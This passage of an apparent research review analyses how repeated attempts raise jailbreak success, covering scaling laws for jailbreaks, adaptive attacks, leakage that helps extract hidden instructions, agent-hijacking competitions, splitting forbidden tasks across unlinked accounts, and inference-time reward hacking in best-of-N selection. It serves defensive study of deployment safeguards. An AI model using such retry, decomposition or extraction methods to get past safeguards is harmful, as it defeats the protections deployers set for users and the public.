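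A simpler method did much worse, with an average error of 12 points. It applies the one-prompt formula to the success rate observed for each request, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of producing at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The Beta law accounts for such requests without identifying them.

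Feng and colleagues also used the law to estimate how many attempts a given level of success requires. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that one combination of attack, model and judge would reach 95% success after 466 attempts, and it took 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured figures were 320 and 223. Using more requests also makes the forecasts more accurate. In one set, the average error fell from 2.9 points with 40 requests to 1.7 with 159.

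The attack method that succeeds more often at one attempt may not do so at 1,000. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. To see how this can happen, suppose method A always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while method B has a 5% chance of working at each attempt on any request. A is four times as successful at one attempt, but B passes it at the fifth and reaches 54% by the 15th. Rankings of safeguards can change in the same way, so the one that does better in a single-attempt test may be the worse choice for a service that allows many attempts.

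### An exponent that drifts

A power law with a fixed exponent may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured how quickly the share of holdouts fell at different points on the curve. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. A tenfold increase in attempts removes about a fifth of the holdouts at an exponent of 0.1 and 99% at an exponent of 2.

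Part of a rise like this is expected even under the Beta law, because its exact curve is flatter at small N, but its exponent then levels off at α. Biroli instead assumes that base rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally far from 1 in 1,000. Extremely low base rates become scarce much faster on this curve than under the Beta law, so when N is very large, fewer requests have yet to produce a harmful output. If this is right, a law with a fixed exponent, fitted to a small test, will tend to understate the risk from a very long search.

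Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using up to 400 harmful prompts. The main experiment used 100 versions of each prompt and 300 replies to each version. Biroli also tested two Qwen models on 10,000 versions of each prompt, with one reply to each version. Biroli fitted both laws to the results for up to 100 versions and compared their predictions with the results for up to 10,000. The new law predicted the share of holdouts to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. The Beta law was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and about 2 on the larger.

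These differences are smaller than they sound. On the smaller model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and beyond that the chance that a request would still not have produced a harmful output was below 1 in 1,000. Either law may be good enough for a deployer who wants to know whether the success rate will be 30% or 90%. The disagreement matters more when the deployer has to know whether a particular kind of request will ever produce a harmful output.

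A small set of test prompts can also distort the end of the curve. Other researchers had reported that growth eventually stops following a power law and becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts. Once all but the hardest prompt have produced a harmful output, the curve for the whole set is the curve for that one prompt, which is exponential. In Biroli's data, the change came at around 100 attempts with one judge but had not come by 10,000 with a stricter one. It came earlier with fewer prompts. An extrapolation past that point describes the hardest prompt in the test, and real users may send harder ones.

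### New prompts and new replies

An attacker can try again by sending a new version of the prompt or by asking for another reply to the same version. Biroli found that, at first, both raise the chance of a harmful output equally. With N versions and M replies to each, that chance depends on the product NM as long as M is small. After a handful of replies to the same version, additional ones add less.

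Trying many versions of a prompt can be more effective than repeating one, because all replies to the same version have the same chance of being harmful. Suppose half of all versions have a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply and the other half have no chance. Sampling one reply to each of 100 randomly chosen versions produces at least one harmful reply 99.4% of the time. Sampling 100 replies to a single version does so only about half the time, because half of the versions never produce a harmful reply.

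A per-call cap limits repeated replies to one version of a prompt, which lose value sooner than replies to new versions. Limits on a "regenerate" button and stored answers also restrict this kind of repetition. The ceiling of nmp for repeated calls counts every draw equally, which is still safe but may overstate what a user gains by repeating one prompt many times.

Biroli's results come from medium-sized open models, English prompts and one main set of requests. Biroli also adjusted the attack's strength so that it succeeded on roughly 1–5% of attempts, so the curves don't show how the models would compare under the same attack. The theory covers independent attempts and excludes attackers who revise a prompt after seeing the reply.

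### Forecasting failures that a test has not found

Feng and Biroli ask how many requests produce a harmful output when each gets N attempts. A deployer with millions of users faces a different problem, because nobody will have tested most of the harmful queries it receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger deployment.

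The researchers start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model refuses every time in a short test has a small probability of working, and for a fixed output they can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They then look only at the queries with the highest probabilities, because these create most of the risk.

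The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the surprisal of the worst query (the negative logarithm of its probability of success) by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds one time in a million, a surprisal of 13.8 nats, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The factor is two-thirds, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a surprisal of 6.1 nats, a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have 4.1 nats, or about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale.

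The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some of the other forecasts were far off.

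The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A rival method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time. Typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones, so a method that fits typical queries well can still lead a deployer to underestimate the risk.

Most of these forecasts concerned one exact wording of a harmful answer, but a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. They also found that total risk could become high even when no single query worked often, because many small probabilities add up.

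Such a forecast could reduce the huge number of clean samples a deployer needs to support a claim of a very low base rate. But it replaces some of those samples with an assumption about the shape of the curve. Ten queries determine the line, and a few unusual ones can change it. The largest deployments in the study had a few hundred thousand queries, few enough to test directly, whereas popular services receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but did not show that it does.

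The test queries must also resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model. Past traffic may be a fair guide for ordinary users whose behaviour changes slowly. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts while a model is in use, which would help a deployer notice when the worst queries become more dangerous.

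### How judges and scoring rules change the curve

All these curves depend on judging which replies are harmful, and errors in judging accumulate with N, just as harmful outputs do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each.

The errors can be much larger than this. In Biroli's experiments, one automatic judge flagged 4.4% of replies and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who checked a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never produced a reply labeled harmful. The new law extrapolated about as well under either judge, so the shape of the curve may be more reliable than its height.

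Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without any attack. In a test with one reply per request, none of their three evaluators counted a single success. They then asked for 100 replies to each request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The results depended heavily on the evaluator:

| How the replies were judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
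|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model following a detailed scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal check by a researcher | about 42% |

The first method counts any reply without a refusal phrase, including nonsense. Even by the lowest figure, about 21 of the 50 requests got a harmful answer through repetition alone. The manual check was subjective, and Llama 2 is far behind current models. Still, the experiment shows that one refusal is weak evidence that the next 99 replies will also be refusals.

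Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the number of allowed replies can reverse a comparison between two attack methods. On another older model, one method scored 32% with a single reply per request, while a second scored 64% with up to 25 replies. When each could use at most five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the second method also went from five separate searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the scores vary by chance.

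Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, measured repeatability instead, counting an attack as successful only if the judge rated it harmful ten times out of ten. Scores fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack scored 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. Some comparisons used as few as ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a score by ten percentage points.

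A stricter rule of this kind removes lucky verdicts, but a deployer should not use it to measure the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose a prompt gets a truly harmful reply 80% of the time. Ten attempts will all produce harmful replies only 11% of the time, but they will almost always produce at least one, which is what matters to an attacker who needs only one good answer. It is better to use repeated verdicts to check whether a particular reply is really harmful, and then count how many attempts it took to get it.

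### Attempts that learn from earlier replies

So far, each attempt has been independent of the ones before it. In *adaptive attempts*, the attacker reads each reply and uses it to choose the next prompt. The ceiling on the risk then depends on the worst prompt that the attacker could reach. Let p_max be that prompt's base rate. Whatever has happened earlier, the next attempt succeeds with a probability of at most p_max, so over N attempts

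probability of at least one harmful output ≤ N · p_max

For an attacker who picks prompts at random, p_max can be replaced by the average base rate, which may be far lower. Suppose there are 1,000 possible prompts, of which 999 never work and one works half the time. The average base rate is 1 in 2,000, so a random search takes about 2,000 attempts on average. If each reply instead reveals which half of the remaining prompts contains the working one, the attacker can find it in about ten attempts and needs about two more to get the harmful output. After those 12 attempts the attacker has probably succeeded, but the ceiling based on the average base rate would be only 0.6%.

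A test that samples prompts at random measures the average chance of a harmful output. To estimate p_max, a deployer needs people or programs to search for the worst prompt, and even a long search gives only a lower bound, because someone else may find a worse one. Underestimating p_max is a more serious problem for a quota than a slightly wrong exponent. The quota of 100 draws in the earlier example offers almost no protection if one reachable prompt produces a harmful output half the time.

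In CAISI's agent tests, developing new attacks raised the success rate more than repeating attacks did. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model using some of the tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, an increase of 70 points. In the other CAISI test, repeating the attacks 25 times raised the success rate by 23 points. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank and a travel service.

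Attackers can also learn from one another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, though far more on some than on others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attack discovered on someone else's model can therefore raise a deployer's p_max without any attempts on the deployer's own service.

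### How much each reply reveals

How quickly an adaptive attacker improves depends on what the replies reveal. An attacker learns little from a bare refusal, but may learn how close the attempt came if the model also displays its reasoning or the probability it gave to each token. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured this as the mutual information I between a reply and the attacker's target, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

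They state that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

queries. At ε = 1%, this is about 6.6/I. A deployer who could measure I would then know how many queries any attacker needs, however clever. The printed proof does not establish this for a yes-or-no target, and the bound is false in that case. If the target is a fair yes-or-no fact and each reply reveals it completely, I is one bit and a single query is enough. The formula would require seven.

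The error is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links wrong guesses to missing information. For a fair yes-or-no target, the replies must, by this inequality, supply at least 1 − h(ε) bits in total, where h(ε) is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker is wrong with probability ε. That amount never exceeds one bit, but Kaneko and Baldwin's proof replaces it with log2(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 1%, the correct amount is 0.92 bits, so the correct bound is 0.92/I queries, about a seventh of the one they state.

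The argument works better when the target is one of many possible texts, such as the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. With K equally likely texts, the bound is

N ≥ [(1 − ε) · log2 K − 1] / I

For K = 2^100 and ε = 1%, the attacker needs at least 98/I queries, far more than 6.6/I. The simpler formula is therefore valid here, as it is whenever K is large enough. But the theory describes how an attacker learns a fact, such as the identity of a fixed text. An attacker who wants a harmful answer has to make the model produce one, and knowing that the last attempt failed does not make the next one succeed.

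The experiments do not depend on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models on three tasks: extracting hidden instructions, getting harmful answers, and recovering text the model had supposedly been made to forget. They estimated the information, I, with a trained neural network and plotted it against the number of queries each attack needed, using logarithmic scales for both. A slope of −1 means doubling the information halves the number of queries.

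The average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that used a fixed set of prompts. Extra information therefore brought little or no consistent benefit to the fixed-prompt attacks, which is what we would expect if only adaptive attackers use the replies. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning.

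These counts are rough guides. The neural network gives only a lower estimate of the information, and the researchers stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. On the harmful-answer task, a reply counted as a success if a moderation tool flagged it in any category, a much weaker standard than requiring useful help with something dangerous. Displayed reasoning may also help an attacker in ways a single number does not capture.

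Even so, the measured slopes suggest that a deployer can slow an adaptive search without limiting the number of calls. It can withhold token probabilities and raw reasoning, and word its refusals so that they don't explain what triggered them. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that less random output revealed less and made attacks take longer. Returning fewer samples per call can help too. If a caller sees all four candidates, each can provide a clue for the next prompt. A caller who sees only the one that the deployer's score picked usually learns less, and never more.

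Such measures make the model less useful to honest users, who may need to know why it refused a request or how it reached an answer. They also make the worst prompt harder to find but do not lower p_max, so once an attacker has found and shared that prompt, the next person can use it on the first attempt.

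## How well users and programs can pick out what they want

A request counts towards success at N even if the attacker can't tell which reply is harmful. An attacker who can't tell gains nothing from extra replies, because picking one at random from 1,000 gives the same chance of a harmful reply as asking once.

*Coverage* is the chance that a wanted output appears among the draws. *Selection* is the chance that the selector keeps one. Coverage never falls as the number of draws, N, grows, but selection can rise, level off or fall, depending on the selector.

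### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is of the kind a program is searching for. A checker accepts all of these and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. In 100,000 draws there are about 100 target outputs and 99,900 others, of which the checker accepts about 999. Only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted outputs are the right kind.

Ten times as many draws would produce ten times as many correct and incorrect accepted outputs, so the share that is correct would still be 9%. A program that keeps the first accepted output needs about 91 draws on average and gets a wrong output ten times out of eleven. Coverage, the chance that at least one draw is correct, rises from 63% after 1,000 draws to over 99% after 5,000.

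If p is the base rate of wanted outputs and f is the share of the others that the checker accepts, then

share of accepted outputs that are wanted = p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

N does not appear in the formula. The table shows how the share depends on p and f:

| Unwanted outputs accepted (f) | Wanted: 1 in 10 | Wanted: 1 in 1,000 | Wanted: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 92% | 9% | 0.1% |
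| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A checker that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, because the wanted outputs become rarer while its mistakes stay just as common. Repeating the same check doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes each time. In the example, adding a second check with a 1% error rate and errors independent of the first's would raise the share of accepted outputs that are wanted from 9% to 91%.

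Rejecting correct outputs does much less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a checker never accepts a wrong output but rejects half of the correct ones, the program only needs twice as many draws.

### Voting without a checker

A program that can't check answers can draw many and keep the most common one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a maths question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. In 1,000 draws, the correct answer will almost certainly appear, but the program will almost certainly keep the wrong answer because it appears more often.

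As N grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They measured it on 500 competition maths problems, using 256 answers to each from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting got only 45% right and improved little after about 64 answers.

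Voting can succeed even when most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of voting's successes came from the other 80%.

The gap was smaller for stronger models on easier questions. On grade-school maths, coverage reached 100% for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B with 10,000 samples, while voting reached 87% and 97% respectively. Those samples came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which had found that three ways of choosing an answer, including voting and a learned score, stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising past 95%. All these models are old and weak by current standards, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

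Bay and Yearick describe a second ceiling, which affects testers. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together because the question is equally hard for all of them. If ρ is the correlation between attempts, n attempts give as much information about a model's average accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At the measured correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, 10,000 attempts at one question give only about as much information as two independent attempts. A tester measuring average accuracy therefore learns more by adding questions than by adding attempts. This ceiling does not apply to a person searching for one particular output.

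### The winner's curse

The output that best-of-n selects may have the top score because it is good or because the score overrates it, and a larger n gives more chances for both. The winner of an auction for an oil field tends to overpay for the same reason, since the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated how much oil there is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "hacking threshold" for the n beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

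Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a formula that other researchers had used before them. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share of single draws that score lower than a given output. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at that rank. The average quality of the best-of-N pick is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The factor N·u^(N−1) gives the relative likelihood that the winner comes from rank u. For N = 1, every rank is equally likely. For N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time. A score can therefore rank outputs well overall and still fail in best-of-64 if it is wrong about the top 1%.

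Suppose the outputs in the lower half of the ranking are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad but flattering, and the top 0.1% are good. The chance of picking a good output is

| Draws | 1 | 3 | 50 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good pick | 40% | 61% | 5% | 99% |

In this example, true quality changes direction twice as n grows, rising, collapsing and then recovering. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* states a theorem that it can change direction at most once. The example meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem needs a further assumption, such as that quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does.

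They also work out what happens if the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the selected output's quality keeps improving towards that limit with more draws. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, its quality levels off. If very large errors are common enough, extra draws eventually bring its quality back down to that of a random draw. It can fall below that level if the largest errors occur on bad outputs.

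The failure seems uncommon at moderate N. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned scores on five tasks, with 32 replies to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of replies by score were at least as good as the average reply. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one score, correctness was highest when choosing between two replies and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, correctness was highest with a single reply, and choosing among 32 lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

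A test with 32 samples cannot show how well selection works with 10,000. If scores are wrong only for the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 outputs, the error can change the success rate by at most 0.04 percentage points when the highest-scoring of 4 samples is chosen, but by up to 63 points when the choice is from 10,000.

Huang and colleagues give conditions under which best-of-N works well. Let true quality run from 0 to 1, and let ε² be the score's average squared error on ordinary draws. C measures how rare good replies are, so if they make up 1 in 100 draws, C is 100. Once N is large enough to find good replies, the shortfall from the quality of those replies is, up to constant factors, at most

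C · log(1/ε²) / N + √(N·ε²)

The first part shrinks as more draws turn up more good replies. The second grows because more draws also turn up more replies that the score overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in the worst case and isn't just a result of a loose bound. Ignoring logarithms, the best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so if the score's typical error ε falls to an eighth, the best number of samples quadruples.

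Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can fall short of what other methods guarantee. It comes close to the best possible guarantee if no good reply has to be made much more likely than it is under the base distribution. If a few do, the average ratio C can be modest even when the largest ratio is very large, and best-of-N may then do much worse.

A deployer can choose n with this trade-off in mind, but a customer can get around that choice by calling repeatedly. Someone who makes 50 calls capped at four samples each and ranks the replies by the same score gets best-of-200 quality, which may be worse than a single call's.

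Returning several candidates reduces the damage from a bad score if the user can recognize the best one. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that draw N samples and return k, of which only the best counts. In the worst case, the shortfall of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(N·ε²/k), so returning four candidates instead of one halves this lower bound. The paper's own method discards rare answers, then returns the k with the highest scores, and its performance does not get worse as N grows. This method suits maths, where the same answer comes up repeatedly, but not long texts, where nearly every draw is unique.

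### People who ask again

Chat logs can hide how often people regenerate a reply. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with regenerated replies as separate branches. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) kept only one branch of each conversation because its analysis needed a single thread. Companies can measure regeneration directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines a "retry rate", the share of replies that users regenerate at least once, and uses it as a measure of engagement.

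Published data mostly covers repeated messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 4.8% of the messages repeated a request with nothing new, and 26.5% tried again with feedback or clarification. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 recruited people did tasks of their own choice with one of 20 models. Only 2.9% of their messages retried or revised an earlier task and 2.3% asked for a variation, while 57% built on what they already had. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different categories, and *ThoughtTrace* limited each task to ten minutes.

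In creative work, people often ask for a specific change instead of a new sample. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative assistant reformulated their requests 44.4% of the time in chat, compared with 33.1% when searching a gallery. In chat, they had mostly seen a result and wanted to change it, for example to "make it bluer".

A few users are much more persistent than average. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) grouped 275,635 story requests to ChatGPT into families of near-identical prompts. About a quarter of the prompts had no near-copy. Among families of at least two prompts, the median size was three and the largest was 1,811. When a prompt revised an earlier one, the earlier one was in a different conversation 94% of the time, so a per-conversation limit would have missed nearly all of these revisions.

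Some users also sent requests again after the model had refused them. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. For the average user, about 36% of resends got past the refusal. People who tried both ways succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. These users needed no skill to pick out the reply they wanted, because anyone can distinguish a story from a refusal.

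These figures show how often people ask again, not which reply they keep. A user is the best judge of which version of a wedding toast is funniest, but may not know which reply to a factual question is right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and they warn that the result may not generalize. Someone might regenerate answers to such a question until one seems right. If they accept right and wrong answers at those rates, and half of the model's answers are right, the answer they accept will be right 46% of the time, compared with 50% for the first answer.

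Other experiments also give reasons to doubt people's judgement:

- Quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) followed an AI persuader 67.5% of the time and a human one 59.9%.
- *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human advisers. They did rate helpful AI advisers as less deceptive than the others, so they were not wholly unable to tell them apart.
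- In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved less towards an AI model's guess when it was wrong, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

These experiments tested how people respond to advice, so they are only indirect evidence about how people choose among several replies.

People can judge whether a reply agrees with them much more easily than whether it is true. Suppose someone is worried about a mole but doesn't want to see a doctor. The model recommends a check-up nine times in ten and says there is no need one time in ten. If the user keeps pressing "regenerate" until the reply is reassuring, they have a 65% chance of getting one within ten tries. They can recognise a reassuring reply every time, but they aren't selecting for truth. A per-call cap doesn't prevent this, and neither does a score that favours accurate replies, unless it makes the reassuring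 ones much rarer.

### Programs with automatic checks

A program can apply the same check to thousands of outputs, but it accepts anything that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with simple programming tasks. They sampled programs from a model until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much fuller set to see whether it worked.

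Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the more thorough ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers counted a faulty program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that take many attempts are usually hard, so correct programs are rare and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Current models write far better code, but the same problem arises on tasks that are hard for them.

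Better tests can help more than more samples. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and the tests let through 5% of the wrong programs, only 17% of the programs that pass are correct. Tests that let through 0.1% of the wrong programs would raise this to 91%.

Even tests that perfectly identify working programs can select for harm they don't cover. Suppose 1% of draws are correct, harmless programs, another 1 in 10,000 work correctly but contain a back door, and the rest fail. About 1 in 100 of the programs that pass then has a back door. A customer who only wanted working code is therefore about 100 times as likely to get a back door as from a single draw, far above the four-fold limit for one capped call.

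Mathematics has the closest thing to an exact selector. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as having no false positives, so a program that uses one can pick out a correct proof whenever any attempt produces one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one proof. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

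Checking answers by computer can work even for very large searches. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. The check made it possible to accept the proof without trusting the agents that wrote it, however many of their other ideas had failed.

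OpenAI was running its own models, so no deployer's cap applied. But a customer with a proof checker and enough money could run a large search through capped calls, because the checker can test candidates from separate calls.

### What attackers can check

Attackers can check some harmful outputs immediately. A scammer can read a fake bank message and judge whether it is convincing. A hacker can run an exploit on a test machine, and someone who hijacks a payment agent can see whether the money arrives. For these harms, an attacker's chance of finding a working output is close to coverage, the chance that at least one attempt produces one.

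Other outputs are much harder to check. Someone without training who asks how to make a dangerous substance may get instructions that are fluent and wrong. Testing them takes materials and time, and may injure the person or attract attention. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies is correct and the person can spot 90% of the flawed ones. Only about 1% of the remaining replies are correct. If each trial takes a month, finding a correct one takes about 100 trials on average, or more than eight years, however many extra replies the person collects.

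That protection disappears if the attacker finds a better way to choose among the replies. An expert accomplice could read them, or another AI model could grade them. The model itself could also help work out why a trial failed, which is one reason OpenAI worries about repeated, tailored help with biological weapons.

An attacker who can't check the answers could also use voting, for example by asking for one quantity many times and taking the most common answer. Voting works if the model's most common answer is correct, and a few dozen samples may be enough. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also assumes that the model usually gets the instructions wrong. If a capable model has stopped refusing and most of its replies are correct, the attacker may not need to select among them.

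### Where a cap matters least

A deployer's cap matters least when a person or program outside the call can easily and reliably recognize a wanted output, because they can then spread the search over many capped calls. Such outputs include proofs, code with thorough tests, exploits that an attacker can run, and replies that tell people what they hope to hear.

Lowering the cap also does little against people who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, because extra draws don't help them much. It has the most effect when the deployer uses its own score to choose the output and the caller acts on that output without checking it, as the invoice agent does. A small n then keeps the choice away from the extreme scores, where the winner's curse is worst.

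## Whether many attempts can be traced to one actor

A per-account quota limits the draws an attacker can make from one account, but an attacker with 50 accounts can make 50 times as many unless the service finds out that the accounts belong together. *Linkage* is evidence that several accounts or requests serve the same actor. How well a quota on total draws works depends on how reliably the service can establish linkage.

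### The price of another account

Suppose each account may make K draws, and an actor has A accounts that the service cannot connect. The total is then

N ≤ K × A

With a quota of 100 draws and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

| Accounts | Total draws | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% |
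| 1,000 | 100,000 | over 99.9% |

The attacker needs about 100 accounts on average to get one harmful output. If a new account costs $1, including the email address and payment card behind it, the attacker spends about $100 on accounts. An account would have to cost more than $10 to deter someone who expects to gain $1,000.

Linking accounts reduces the number of separate quotas an attacker gets. If the service correctly sorts the attacker's 100 accounts into groups of ten and gives each group a single quota, the attacker gets 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, and the chance of success falls from 63% to 9.5%. But wrong links penalize honest users. If 5,000 students reach the service through one university network and the service treats the network address as one person, they must all share 100 draws.

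### Two situations with the same record

Sometimes a service cannot trace attempts to one actor, however carefully it studies its records. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved this for attackers who split a forbidden task into parts that are harmless separately. Suppose three accounts with nothing visible in common each ask for one part of a three-part task. The accounts may belong to three strangers with unrelated projects, or to one person who combines the answers outside the service. The service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times in both cases.

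A rule for allowing or blocking requests can use only what the service receives, so it gives the same results in both situations. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker complete the task, but blocking one also blocks the stranger who had a good reason to send it. More analysis doesn't help, because anything the service computes from the record, such as a suspicion score or a summary, is also the same in both situations.

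The same argument applies to counting samples, though Sun and colleagues did not study this. If 25 accounts each take four samples for similar prompts, the provider can't tell from the record whether 25 people took four samples each or one person took 100. This matters less if a single reply is harmful by itself, because an output classifier can block that reply without knowing who asked for it.

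How much a defence burdens legitimate users depends on whether they have established accounts. Suppose a few companies with long-standing accounts make most of the legitimate requests for a certain part, while the attacker uses a new account. The service can then refuse that part to new accounts and inconvenience hardly anyone. If most legitimate users also have new accounts, the same rule blocks them.

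Let d be the share of legitimate requests for these parts that the service would have to block to stop every attack, and β the share it is willing to block. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − β/d when β is less than d, and never succeeds otherwise. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, d was 0.80% when the legitimate requests for each part came from a stable, recognizable group, and 17.54% when every legitimate user looked new.

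Retries make things worse for the service. A blocked attacker tries again, but so does a blocked customer, and every extra refusal uses up more of the allowance β. With up to R attempts at each part, the success rate becomes

1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)·β])

or zero if this is negative. For a service willing to block 1% of the legitimate requests, the formula gives:

| Attempts at each part | Legitimate users in stable groups | Median of randomly generated groupings | Every legitimate user looks new |
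|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 16 | 92% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

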